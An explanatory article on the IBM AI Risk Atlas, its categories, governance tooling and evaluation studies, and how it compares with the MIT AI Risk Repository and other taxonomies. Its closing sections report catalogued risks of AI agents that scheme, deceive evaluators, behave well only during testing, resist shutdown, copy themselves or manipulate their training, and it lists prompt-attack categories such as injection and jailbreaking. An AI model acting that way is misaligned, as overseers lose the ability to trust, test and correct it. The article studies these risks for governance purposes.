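# The IBM AI Risk Atlas: a taxonomy of risks from generative AI and foundation models

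## What is the IBM AI Risk Atlas, and how does it sort risks?

The IBM AI Risk Atlas is a public catalogue of things that can go wrong with artificial intelligence. IBM publishes it in the online documentation for watsonx, its line of AI products. Each page covers one risk, such as bias in training data or a chatbot making up facts, with a definition, a reason for concern and a few labels. The July 2025 edition contains 95 entries.

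The Atlas is a taxonomy that sorts risks into named and defined groups. It began with the risks of foundation models. *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper from IBM's AI Ethics Board, defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most such models are large and generative, which means they produce text, images or other content. They usually learn from unlabelled data by self-supervision, in which the training exercises are made from the data itself, for instance by hiding a word for the model to guess. Training a foundation model is expensive, but adapting it to a new task is comparatively cheap. A bank that adapts another organisation's model to write customer letters therefore takes on the faults of training data that the bank did not choose.

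The Atlas later grew to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to reach a goal, for example by calling software tools. IBM uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI system" interchangeably. IBM's white paper *AI agents* (March 2025) lists four characteristics that such systems can have: people have limited insight into how they work; they choose their own tools and resources, so they may act unexpectedly; they become more complex as that freedom of choice grows; and some of their actions have irreversible effects.

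### Where the Atlas came from

IBM researchers were measuring some AI risks well before generative models became popular. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025), a paper by IBM staff, traces the company's risk catalogue back to work on fairness, explainability, privacy, uncertainty and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberately misleading input). That work produced open-source toolkits, such as AI Fairness 360 and Adversarial Robustness 360, that developers could use to measure problems and sometimes reduce them. The toolkits dealt with older, non-generative models, such as those that score loan applications.

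Generative models brought problems that the toolkits did not initially cover. They are more complex than earlier models, learn from far more data, and can give different answers to the same question. Researchers and the public began to report hallucinations, poorly curated training data and attacks through the prompt (the input that a user gives the model). According to Bagehorn and colleagues, people were identifying risks faster than anyone could build ways to measure them.

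The AI Ethics Board responded with the white paper of February 2024. It credits two executive sponsors and 25 workstream members, three of whom (Michael Hind, David Piorkowski and Kush Varshney) later co-wrote the Atlas paper. The white paper already contains much of the Atlas in table form, and IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* presents the Atlas as an interactive guide to the white paper's taxonomy. But the Atlas splits the white paper's single row for prompt-based attacks into four entries and renames "Dangerous advice" to "Incomplete advice". A row called "Informed consent", on data that a developer may lawfully collect but perhaps should not use without asking, has no entry in either the March or the July 2025 list, and the Atlas paper does not explain why.

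Bagehorn and colleagues state three aims for the catalogue. The first was to collect all known AI risks in one place, so that people discussing them would share a vocabulary. The second was to find new risks that nobody could yet measure or mitigate well, as a guide to research. The third was to support governance by use, which means working out which risks matter for a particular purpose and setting. This third aim explains much of the catalogue's form, since a company reviewing the list for each project needs short, separate items that it can accept or dismiss. IBM has since added the list to watsonx.governance, its commercial software for documenting and monitoring AI systems, and to an open-source toolkit that Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risk Atlas Nexus*.

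IBM does not explain clearly how it chose the entries. Bagehorn and colleagues say they drew on prior research, real-world examples and experts in the field, but they do not name the experts, describe a literature search or set out a test that a risk had to pass. For agents, IBM does state a rule that it lists only risks that agents introduce or make worse. For the other entries, readers usually cannot find out why IBM included them or which candidates it rejected.

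The launch date is also a little uncertain. IBM researchers have cited the Atlas as a 2023 work, but the dated evidence suggests early 2024. The white paper came out in February 2024, and the machine-readable record for the entry "Impact on the environment", which appears in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, has a creation date of 6 March 2024. An undated early version of the "Hallucination" page repeats the white paper's definition word for word, which is consistent with the Atlas following the paper. An unpublished draft may well have existed in 2023.

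### Categories, dimensions and descriptors

IBM sorts every entry in three ways. The top level is the category, which is based on where the risk originates. The five current categories are training data, inference, output, non-technical and agentic. Inference is the stage at which a finished model receives input and computes a response.

Each category is divided into dimensions, which are themes such as fairness, privacy or robustness. A dimension can appear in more than one category. Privacy appears under training data, inference, output and agentic risks, because personal information can enter or leave a system at several points. Someone who cares only about privacy can go straight to those groups. The diagram in the July 2025 paper uses 16 different dimension names across the five categories.

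The descriptor labels a risk by how new it is. IBM's *AI risk atlas*, the index page of the catalogue as it stood on 7 February 2025, explains three descriptors. A traditional risk applies to older models as well as generative ones. An amplified risk may also apply to older models, but generative AI makes it worse. A specific risk is new and belongs to generative AI. When IBM added agents, it created two more descriptors, "amplified by agentic AI" and "specific to agentic AI". Of the 95 entries in the July 2025 list, 11 are traditional, 31 are amplified by generative AI, 31 are specific to generative AI, 17 are amplified by agentic AI and 5 are specific to agentic AI.

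These labels are judgements, and IBM has revised several. The white paper listed retraining a model on its own undesirable output as a new risk, whereas the Atlas lists it as amplified. "Nonconsensual use", which covers deepfakes made without a person's consent, was labelled amplified in March 2025. By July IBM had relabelled it as specific to generative AI, although its definition had not changed. IBM publishes no measure of amplification, so outsiders cannot check which label is right.

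### One entry taken apart: "Hallucination"

For example, the Atlas entry on hallucination, IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI* (19 June 2025), has three labels at the top: the dimension is robustness, the category is output, and the descriptor is "specific to generative AI".

IBM defines hallucinations as factually inaccurate or untruthful content "with respect to the model's training data or input", and adds that people also call this a lack of faithfulness or groundedness. An older version of IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI* did not mention training data or input, and gave the definition as "Generation of factually inaccurate or untruthful content." If a model learns a false date from its training data and repeats it, that is plainly a hallucination under the older wording, but it may not be under the newer wording, read literally, because the output agrees with the data. The newer definition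 is easier to check, since a tester can compare a summary with the document it summarises, but it is further from what most users worry about, which is whether the answer is true.

The concern comes next, which is IBM's term for the reason a risk matters. False output can mislead users and spread further through later documents. It can harm both a model's owners and its users. The older page also included a warning that businesses might face fines, damage to their reputation and other legal consequences. That warning appeared in many rows of the white paper, but IBM has since removed it from most entries. A version of it remained under "Jailbreaking" in the March 2025 list but was gone by July. The concerns now focus more on harm to people and less on harm to the company, though several still mention financial or reputational damage.

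The page then gives an example from the press. A lawyer working on an aviation injury claim used ChatGPT for research and cited court cases that the chatbot had invented. When asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that they were. The lawyer did not check, and the court imposed sanctions. IBM notes that such examples are for illustration only. A single case does not show how often the problem occurs.

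Another field in the entry lists related risks in other taxonomies: "Confabulation" in the framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and "Overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. A further field holds an identifier, a short tag and a web link, so that software can refer to the entry without depending on its title. The definitions in the Atlas paper have no field for likelihood or severity, so users have to judge from the use case how much a hallucination matters.

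### From 67 entries to 95

The Atlas paper exists in two versions, and the difference between them is the best record of how the catalogue grew. Bagehorn and colleagues submitted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in July. A count of the definitions in each version gives these totals:

| Category | March 2025 text | July 2025 revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training data | 16 | 16 |
| Inference | 12 | 18 |
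| Output | 21 | 21 |
| Non-technical | 18 | 18 |
| Agentic | – | 22 |
| Total | 67 | 95 |

The July figures agree with the numbers that the paper's own diagram gives for each dimension.

Training data risks arise before a model is in use. "Data poisoning" is when someone deliberately adds corrupted samples to the training set. "Reidentification" is the risk that people can still be recognised in data after a developer has removed their names. Several entries are legal constraints more than hazards. For example, "Data transfer restrictions" covers laws that stop data from crossing a border, and the stated concern is that a model will then learn from a poorer sample.

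IBM's inference category lists risks in the input to a finished model. "Confidential data in prompt" refers to secrets that users type in themselves. A "Membership inference attack" is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Between March and July, IBM added six prompt attacks to this category: social hacking, direct instructions, indirect instructions, context overload, specialized tokens and encoded interactions. The Atlas already had prompt injection, jailbreaking, prompt leaking and prompt priming. The February 2025 index put attacks of this kind under the robustness dimension, while the July diagram has a separate dimension for prompt attacks, with nine entries, and another for the manipulation of model behaviour.

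The output category, the largest until July, includes both failures and misuse. "Copyright infringement" and "Toxic output" can happen without anyone intending them, while "Spreading disinformation" requires someone who wants to deceive. "Dangerous use" covers every use of a generative model intended solely to harm people, with no separate entries for biological or chemical weapons.

IBM's non-technical category covers legal, governance and societal risks. "Legal accountability" concerns models for which nobody is clearly responsible. "Unrepresentative risk testing" means testing a model under conditions unlike those of its actual use. "Human exploitation" concerns the pay and working conditions of the people who prepare training data.

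The agentic category accounts for most of the growth. It was missing from the index of 7 February 2025 but was in the documentation by 27 May, the date on IBM's *Function calling hallucination risk for AI*. The category therefore reached the online catalogue before the revised paper came out. The function-calling entry covers agents that ask a tool to do the wrong thing, or the right thing with the wrong settings. The tool may carry out the request before anyone looks, whereas a reader may catch a false sentence from a chatbot. IBM's *Redundant actions risk for AI* covers agents that repeat the same steps without making progress, wasting money and computing power.

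*Misaligned actions risk for AI* is probably the broadest of IBM's agentic entries. It covers actions that conflict with human values, ethical considerations, guidelines or policies, and its examples range from a biased choice of tools to deceptive tactics and scheming. An engineer would look for biased tool choice and scheming in quite different ways, but a company filling in an assessment has a single entry for both.

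### Where the scheme strains

The five categories sort risks by different criteria. Training data, inference and output are stages in the path from data to answer, while the non-technical category is based on subject matter and the agentic category on the type of system. Agents also have training data, receive input and produce output, so many agentic risks could fit equally well in another category. Some older placements are debatable too. The Atlas lists "inaccessible training data" as an output risk because missing data make a model's answers harder to explain. It lists "poor model accuracy" as an inference risk, although users encounter it in the output.

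The overlap produces near-duplicates. "Impact on Jobs" is non-technical and "AI agents' impact on jobs" is agentic, but both warn of lost income and difficulty retraining workers. There are similar pairs for the environment, human agency, accountability, transparency, explanation, and over- or under-reliance (trusting a system too much or too little). "Decision bias" and "Discriminatory actions" both describe one group gaining an unfair advantage from a model's decisions. On this reading, at least eight of the 22 agentic entries have a close counterpart elsewhere. Similarly, the July definition of prompt injection refers readers to the many types of prompt attack, which the atlas lists as separate entries at the same level. IBM therefore found fewer new dangers than the rise from 67 to 95 entries suggests.

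Some of this repetition is useful. Confidential information has entries under training data, inference, output and agentic risks, and a company would handle each differently. It would screen data before training, warn staff about what they type into prompts, filter answers, and limit which tools an agent can reach. The two entries on jobs are harder to justify, since neither points to a remedy that the other lacks.

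Plain errors are more serious in a catalogue meant to give people a shared vocabulary. The March 2025 text defines "Extraction attack" with the definition for "Attribute inference attack", which is about deducing sensitive facts about people in the training data. That version therefore described the same attack twice and left out model theft. Bagehorn and colleagues corrected this in July, when they defined extraction as an attempt to copy or steal a model by building a substitute that behaves similarly. They also corrected "Prompt priming", whose stated concern had been about jailbreaking.

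The July revision introduced at least one new mistake. In March, the non-technical entry on human agency was about manipulation, in which people who encounter convincing falsehoods may make choices based on false assumptions. In July, that text was replaced, apparently through a copying error, with almost the same wording as the agentic entry "AI agents' Impact on human agency". The non-technical entry now has that title too, but its label still reads "amplified by generative AI". The change removed the list's only entry on how false content weakens a person's power to choose, though "Spreading disinformation" partly covers the topic. The July section on the risk landscape also mentions five categories but lists only four.

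In March 2026, IBM's project page introducing the Atlas to software developers still described it as having four categories, eight months after the paper had moved to five. The online entry for "Impact on the environment" was modified on 22 October 2025, after the paper. The figure of 95 is a count for July 2025, and the online catalogue may have gained or lost entries since then.

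## How do organisations use the Atlas to assess an AI system?

An organisation starts by describing what it wants the AI system to do. IBM's researchers hold that this use case determines which risks in the Atlas matter. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, which is a serious problem when a model summarises search results but perhaps irrelevant when it helps someone brainstorm a story. The question of which risks matter came up less often with older models, because developers usually trained each one for a single problem. A foundation model has many possible uses, so checking it once is not enough.

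IBM offers questionnaires for choosing the relevant entries, a test engine that measures a few of them, and an open-source toolkit for finding controls.

### From answers to a list of risks

Piorkowski and colleagues developed their method using five Atlas entries: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, model usage restrictions and personal information in data. They asked five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, when in a project someone could spot each risk and what conditions would make it possible. The panel identified fourteen conditions, one to five per entry. For prompt injection, one condition was that a malicious user can prompt the model. The team then turned the conditions into questions, many with a note explaining what to consider.

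The questions are split across three questionnaires because no one person on a project knows everything about it. A product owner or domain expert fills in the first while defining the intended use. A data scientist fills in the second from the developer's documentation and public benchmarks when the organisation acquires a model. The third covers the model and its intended use together, for example whether the model's licence allows that use.

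The paper's example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner first describes the problem, the users and the people affected. These answers help whoever later reviews the list of risks, but they don't determine which risks are on it. The owner then says whether people will write the input, whether malicious outsiders could use the system, and whether they could see its replies. For a public chatbot the answers are all yes, so prompt injection is added to the list.

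For toxic output, the data scientist says whether anyone screened the training data for hateful content, and whether they found and removed any. If the documentation doesn't mention screening, Piorkowski and colleagues would still list the risk because there is no evidence against it, but they let each organisation set the final rule.

The result is a list of "potential risks", and people still have to decide which are relevant. Piorkowski and colleagues call the design a partial solution and report no trial with real project teams. They leave out the Atlas's non-technical risks, such as effects on jobs and the environment, because these do not belong to any one part of an AI system.

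IBM divides the work in the same way in watsonx.governance. In December 2024, it added risk identification assessments for use cases and for new models (IBM, 2024). Cassagnol and Hind, in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, describe a third assessment, for the combination of a use case and a model. They give prompt injection as an example of a risk from the use case, data bias as one from the model, and hallucination as one that can emerge from combining the two.

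The answers produce a list of risks, and risk owners assess each one. IBM lets a use case move forward only when the risk owners have approved every risk or marked it "Not applicable". Cassagnol and Hind also recommend a self-assessment of each applicable risk, which compares the level of risk before controls (inherent risk) with the level that remains afterwards (residual risk).

### Measuring a model

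For a few entries, the organisation can add test results to these judgements. The Model Risk Evaluation Engine is a Python module in watsonx.governance that runs a foundation model on test data and computes scores. It works on IBM's own models and on those of other providers. According to IBM's *Model risk evaluation engine* (2025), it covers eight Atlas entries. Set against the July 2025 list, that leaves 87 of the 95 without a built-in metric:

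| Category | Entries | Entries the engine measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Training data | 16 | None |
| Inference | 18 | Prompt injection, prompt leaking, jailbreaking |
| Output | 21 | Toxic output, harmful output, hallucination, output bias, harmful code generation |
| Non-technical | 18 | None |
| Agentic | 22 | None |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. No test data set can show who is legally accountable for a model. Others look easier to fill. For example, a developer could count how often an agent repeats a step. Cassagnol and Hind say that customers can add their own risks, data sets and scoring functions.

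IBM's documentation says the engine uses one or more "standardized data sets" for each risk, but it does not name them or give the formulas, so customers cannot tell from it what a good hallucination score means. IBM suggests about 50 examples for a quick run and says using all the data takes longer but gives meaningful results.

The engine grades models by percentile. IBM's *Model Risk Configuration* sets the default cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and customers can change them. Because a percentile is a rank, it can help a company choose between models, the main purpose Cassagnol and Hind describe, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough. If every model in the comparison often invents facts, the best of them will still get a good grade. The scores also describe the model in general, and Piorkowski and colleagues warn that such results can mean less for a particular use.

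### How AI Atlas Nexus links risks to controls

AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's open-source toolkit, connects the Atlas to other taxonomies and to possible remedies. It stores everything in a common schema written in LinkML, a data-modelling language. Each record has fields for the risk's definition, related risks, detectors and recommended actions. When IBM ran the toolkit's introductory notebook on 27 November 2025, it loaded 556 risks from all sources.

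Mappings then link records across taxonomies. An exact match joins two entries that mean the same thing, such as the Atlas's "Impact on the environment" and NIST's "Environmental Impacts". A close match joins entries with nearly the same meaning. Broad and narrow matches link a specific risk to a more general one. For example, the Atlas's "Evasion attack" has NIST's "Information Security" as a broad match. A related match is a looser link than any of these. Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Usage Governance Advisor* that one-to-one links are difficult because the taxonomies differ in focus, structure and level of detail.

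The mappings matter because controls are often attached to entries in other taxonomies. In the November 2025 run, the Atlas entry "Toxic output" had no detector or recommended action of its own. Its two close matches in the NIST taxonomy had 30 and 14 recommended actions, and related entries from ShieldGemma, Google's family of safety classifiers, had detectors. A user who starts from the Atlas has to follow the links to reach them, so a bad link can lead to the wrong control. At least one link looks wrong, because the same run lists "Human exploitation", the Atlas entry on the pay and conditions of data workers, as a narrower case of NIST's risk of obscene and abusive content.

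Detectors are programs that check a system's input or output while it is running. IBM trained its own detector, a language model called Granite Guardian, to recognise several kinds of risk in prompts and replies. Bagehorn and colleagues suggest running it alongside an AI system to catch risks such as social bias and prompt injection. They took many of the recommended actions from NIST's risk management framework, and these are mostly steps for people to carry out. Daly and colleagues give an example of such a procedure for a model whose limitations nobody has demonstrated. The company using the model asks the developer to demonstrate them, works out whether they affect the intended use, adds guardrails and checks the output again. If the output is still poor, the company reconsiders using the model.

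### The triage chatbot

Vejsbjerg and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on a medical chatbot. The chatbot assesses a patient's symptoms, identifies possible medical problems and makes recommendations to the patient or a healthcare provider. The user types in this description, picks a language model to act as judge and chooses one of nine taxonomies. The model reasons step by step about which risks apply and proposes a list, which the user reviews.

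In the example, the list includes "Data Privacy", "Information Integrity" and "Confabulation", a NIST risk that the Atlas links to its own "Hallucination" entry. For this chatbot, confabulation could mean inventing a harmless explanation for a dangerous symptom. When the user selects "Confabulation", the toolkit shows the NIST definition, related risks in other taxonomies, benchmarks, risk controls and a small network diagram of the connections. Vejsbjerg and colleagues do not discuss the individual controls or say which would suit a clinic. The user can download the results as a file for colleagues to discuss or for developers to build on. The demonstration does not cover installing a detector or testing the chatbot.

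Usage Governance Advisor, an earlier IBM prototype, does more with the same chatbot description. A language model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire, links them to risks and rates each risk as high, medium or low. The system then compares candidate models. For a measurable risk, a model scores 1, 0 or -1 depending on whether it is above, at or below the average of a set of reference models. The system uses the same scale for facts that no benchmark can measure, such as the licence: 1 for known and acceptable, 0 for unknown, and -1 for known and unacceptable. The company sets out in its own policy what is acceptable and how much each measured risk counts.

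For the triage chatbot, the prototype flags toxic output and shows the relevant test scores and possible remedies. Staff can mark a risk as resolved only after they have implemented, documented and assessed a remedy.

*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) extends the process to systems already in use. It is a set of AI agents built on the toolkit. One agent fills in the questionnaire, another proposes risks, and a person can then correct either result. After launch, Granite Guardian checks live prompts and replies for the chosen risks, while another agent looks for prompts that have drifted from the system's purpose. If either finds a problem, a reporting agent sends an alert.

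### Does the software pick the right risks?

There is little public evidence of how organisations use these tools. *Concepts*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, says that many of IBM's enterprise customers have used the Atlas to think about risks, but gives no names or numbers. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to the online demonstration, positive informal feedback and an exploratory integration with one of IBM's main products. Visits do not show that anyone changed an AI system as a result. The paper gives no figures for how accurately the language model selects risks.

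IBM has tested some of the steps around that selection. Daly and colleagues had a language model fill in questionnaires for 42 invented use cases. On drop-down questions, it was right 40% of the time without examples and 73% with worked examples. Accuracy rose to 91.5% when users could choose from a short list of suggestions, which supports keeping a person involved. However, the test only measured how accurately the forms were filled in, and an organisation could still identify the wrong risks from a correct form.

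The GAF-Guard tests have a similar gap, since Tirupathi and colleagues give no separate score for choosing risks. In a customer-complaints workflow, they compared the agents' responses, including the risks proposed, with reference runs prepared by hand. The agents scored 0.92 for a single run and 0.87 on a stricter measure of consistency over three runs. GAF-Guard's best method for spotting off-topic prompts was 86% accurate on synthetic examples from software development. The researchers also say they cannot guarantee that the system will find every risk.

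In *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025), Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues tested how stable the selections are. They ran the toolkit with the Atlas on three invented systems: a medical assistant that decides whether someone needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector. A language model listed the people involved in each system, such as surgeons, patients and relatives for the medical assistant. The team described the system from each person's position and reworded every description in six ways, some changing only the punctuation. They counted a risk for a person only if it appeared under every rewording that produced any risks.

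The results depended heavily on whose point of view the description took. The verdict differed between at least two people's descriptions for 20 of 30 risks for the fraud detector, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. The verdicts came from a language model, not from real surgeons or patients. The lower medical figure is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because a risk counts as agreed if it fails the rewording test for everyone, and most of the verdicts in the study were "not a risk". Anyone assessing the triage chatbot should therefore run several descriptions and compare the lists.

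*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to an accuracy test, although it used the MIT taxonomy instead of the Atlas. The researchers built a system that searches the web for evidence that a risk applies to a use case. They tested it on 200 cases based on real AI incidents and 120 in which ChatGPT had written a scenario unrelated to the risk. They compared it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model that answered without searching.

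When the prompt stated that a risk applied, the plain model and LITMUS performed almost equally well, and each raised about 30 false alarms in the 120 unrelated cases. When the prompt stated that the risk did not apply, the plain model raised 55 false alarms and LITMUS only 11. But LITMUS missed 23 of the 200 real risks, while the plain model missed none. The plain model is closer to the way AI Atlas Nexus makes its first selection, so the toolkit may well propose too many risks. That wastes reviewers' time, but in a medical setting it is probably better than missing a real risk.

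LITMUS has a different weakness. It treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a risk, which works badly for new dangers. For example, the researchers found much less literature on risks from several interacting agents than on discrimination, and the Atlas's agentic entries would probably have the same problem. The researchers also doubt that a perfect answer key could exist, because equally informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies.

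Bagehorn and colleagues write that "human oversight and manual verification are still essential requirements" for compliance, auditing and regulation. But reviewers who see only the proposed list are better at removing risks that don't apply than at finding missing ones, since the list gives them little reason to think of others. The team behind a triage chatbot could check for missing risks by reading all 95 entries itself. This would be tedious but might take only a day.

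## How does the Atlas compare with the MIT AI Risk Repository and other taxonomies?

A team can look for risks missing from the Atlas's 95 entries by comparing it with other catalogues. The MIT AI Risk Repository is probably the most comprehensive. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere maintain this public database, and its March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

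### A literature review and a working list

The MIT team built its repository from other people's lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review, a literature search with stated rules for what to include. The team found 17,288 records through searches and expert suggestions. They screened 7,945 and stopped when ASReview, a machine-learning program for literature reviews, indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts suggested another 122 documents between May 2024 and December 2025, and 31 of those qualified. The team excluded documents that covered only one kind of risk or did not present an original framework.

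IBM does not describe such a search. Slattery and colleagues also publish a database of the documents they used, and the Atlas has no equivalent. Readers can use the database to trace a risk to its source and check whether a particular catalogue, such as IBM's, contributed to the total.

The MIT repository's total of 1,725 risks and the Atlas's 95 are not comparable. Slattery and colleagues counted every category and subcategory in each document, so a heading such as "Privacy risks" and a narrower item beneath it count as two. A risk that appears in ten documents counts ten times. The average document contributed about 23 risks, so the Atlas is long for a single framework.

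### Who, why and when

Slattery and colleagues sort their collection in two ways. The causal taxonomy has three parts, and each risk gets one label for each:

| Part | Labels | Meaning of "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other | People and AI cause the risk together, or the source is unclear |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | The source does not specify the intention |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, other | The risk spans both periods, or the source gives no time |

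"Intentional" has a particular meaning here. It covers any outcome that someone, or some AI system, expected when pursuing a goal.

The team could apply these labels to 1,480 risks, or 86% of the total. Many of the others were too vague, and some were not risks at all. One source, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining what the danger was. Of the risks it labeled, the team put 21% under "other" for the entity, because the original documents often do not make clear whether a person or a machine is at fault.

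The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the harm they do. Its seven domains, each with several subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The team placed 1,506 risks, 87% of the total, in this taxonomy.

IBM's dimensions serve roughly the same purpose as MIT's domains, but the Atlas doesn't label whether a risk is intentional. "Data poisoning" is an attack and "Data contamination" is usually an accident, but the Atlas classifies both only as training data risks. A security team that wants a list of possible attacks has to read the definitions to find them.

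### One mapping, step by step

IBM's toolkit adds the missing labels by linking Atlas entries to MIT's taxonomies. For example, the entry "Evasion attack" covers slightly altering the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong result, such as putting stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In the toolkit run of November 2025, IBM linked this entry to four MIT labels. The entity is "human" because a person makes the stickers, the intent is "intentional" because that person wants the car to misread the sign, and the timing is "post-deployment" because the attack needs a finished model. The fourth label is subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks, which includes manipulating a system into unsafe behaviour.

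All four labels are reasonable, but the toolkit records them as the same kind of link, a "related match". The link to subdomain 2.2 connects descriptions of similar dangers. The link to "human" only records who is responsible, so a user who follows it to other entries will find risks with nothing else in common. MIT's "AI" label, for example, leads to 17 Atlas entries, including copyright infringement, hallucination and environmental damage.

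Some of the labels are also doubtful. IBM links "Impact on the environment" to "AI" and "post-deployment", although its definition includes the energy and water used in training. Training happens before deployment, and people decide to do it. MIT's "other" label for timing, which covers risks that span both periods, would fit better.

The mapping also seems out of date with the Atlas. In the November run, MIT's "post-deployment" label was linked to 41 Atlas entries, but none of the 22 agentic entries was among them, although agents mostly cause harm once they are in use. The six prompt attacks that IBM had added by July 2025 were missing too.

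### Related does not mean equivalent

The Atlas's links to other taxonomies can be loose. Its "Hallucination" page lists two related risks under the same heading without marking how they differ. NIST's "Confabulation" is nearly a synonym for hallucination, while OWASP's "Overreliance" is a human behavior.

The lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented court cases without checking them suffered from both problems, so the link is a useful reminder that anyone worried about one should consider the other. It does not show that the two are the same risk, or that a remedy for one will work for the other. A detector that compares answers with source documents may catch invented cases, but it does not teach users to check answers themselves, and they might check less if errors became rarer.

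The Atlas entry "Over- or under-reliance" is a better match for OWASP's item. The "Hallucination" page that Bagehorn and colleagues reproduced in March 2025 also points to version 1.1 of OWASP's list, while IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* refers to version 2.0, so such links need updating. IBM describes its mappings as "proposed" on the toolkit's download page, *AI Atlas Nexus*, which is about the right level of confidence.

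Agreement between taxonomies can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers borrow from each other. For example, the Unified Control Framework, a list from Credo AI, includes an item titled "Dangerous or violent content (IBM, 2024)". A link between that item and the Atlas does not show that two groups identified the same risk independently.

### Smaller and more specialised lists

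The NIST, OWASP and AIR 2024 taxonomies each have a narrower purpose. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, groups risks into 12 broad areas and suggests actions for each. OWASP's list for language models identifies ten security risks for developers to guard against. Zeng and colleagues based AIR 2024 on the wording of eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and a related benchmark, AIR-Bench, tests models against it.

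Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has its own taxonomy. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) say they split a risk when it needs two test methods and merge two risks when auditors would always test them together.

| Taxonomy | Main purpose | What one item represents | Size |
|---|---|---|---:|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Assessing a use case | A risk and the reason for concern | 95 |
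| MIT AI Risk Repository | Comparing frameworks | A category or subcategory from a source document | 1,725 |
| NIST generative AI profile | Managing risk in an organisation | A broad area with suggested actions | 12 |
| OWASP list for language models | Securing applications | A security risk | 10 |
| AIR 2024 | Testing models against rules | A type of risk from a law or company policy | 314 |
| Eticas taxonomy | Auditing a system | A risk that one test method can assess | 70 |

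How much each entry covers matters more than how many entries a taxonomy has. NIST treats "Information Security" as a single area, while the Atlas has nine entries for prompt attacks alone. A manager deciding who should be responsible for security may prefer NIST's broad category, but an engineer writing tests needs something closer to the Atlas's level of detail.

### Weapons, deception and loss of control

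The Atlas is less detailed on catastrophic risks than the MIT repository. MIT's subdomain 4.2, on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, includes malware, lethal autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. IBM's nearest entry is "Dangerous use", defined as using a generative model "with the sole intention of harming people".

IBM's *Dangerous use risk for AI*, the online page for this entry, does mention two of these dangers, using examples from the press. In one, Microsoft warned that state-backed hackers were using OpenAI's models to refine their scripts. In the other, language models in test scenarios helped to plan a biological attack, for instance by comparing how much harm different agents could do. IBM notes that it was unclear how much the models added to what was already easy to find online.

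Examples do not give an assessor separate items to work through. Testing whether a model can write malware takes different experts and methods from testing whether it can help someone grow a pathogen, but both concerns fall under the same entry. The definition is also oddly narrow. It requires harming people to be the sole intention, but a criminal who attacks a hospital's computers for ransom wants money. MIT has a separate subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

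NIST's list has only 12 areas, but one of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities. A user of IBM's toolkit can reach that area from the Atlas risk "Dangerous use" by going through "Violent Crimes", a category in the AILuminate safety benchmark, but would have to know what to look for.

For dangers from AI systems themselves, the main Atlas entry is "Misaligned actions". IBM gives five ways in which such actions can occur:

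- An agent applies a learned goal wrongly in a new situation.
- Someone uses an agent for a purpose beyond its intended use.
- An agent chooses tools or resources in a biased way.
- An agent develops a capacity for scheming and uses deception to reach its goal.
- An agent compromises its values in order to work with another agent or tool.

The second is a decision by a person, and the third may be an ordinary fairness problem. The fourth could undermine the assessment, since an agent that deceives people may also behave well only during testing. IBM gives the same one-sentence concern for all five, that misaligned actions can harm people.

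MIT's nearest subdomain, 7.1, covers AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It is also broad, but it contains separate records, two of which appear on the third-party site PromptRiskDB. *Active loss of control*, labelled "post-deployment", describes systems that hide their activities, resist shutdown, copy themselves or acquire outside resources. *Deceptive Alignment & Manipulation*, labelled "pre-deployment", describes systems that mislead their evaluators or manipulate their own training. The distinction is useful because a company that starts looking for deception only once an agent is in use may be too late.

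MIT also has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities, which covers what a model can do, regardless of anyone's intent. The Atlas has no such entry. Under "Dangerous use", IBM calls for careful evaluation of models that could harm people, but it does not list the abilities to test for.

These gaps make some sense for a catalogue aimed at companies that use models. A bank with a mortgage chatbot has little need for five entries on weapons. But that detail matters to a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model, and IBM develops models too. MIT's repository is not enough for this decision either, because a taxonomy does not set a limit on how capable a released model can be.

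The Atlas covers agents better than most other taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues found risks from several interacting AI systems in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. IBM mentions such interactions in several entries, including "Exploit trust mismatch", where an attacker takes advantage of weak checks between agents. But the MIT repository has a subdomain for the concentration of power among the owners of AI systems, which none of IBM's 12 entries on societal impact covers.

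### The Eticas critique

Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the most detailed outside assessment of the Atlas. They call it "among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks" and note that it already covers agents, but they have two main complaints. All three work for Eticas, which sells audits, and disclose that interest. Eticas also has friendly ties to IBM, whose toolkit includes the Eticas taxonomy.

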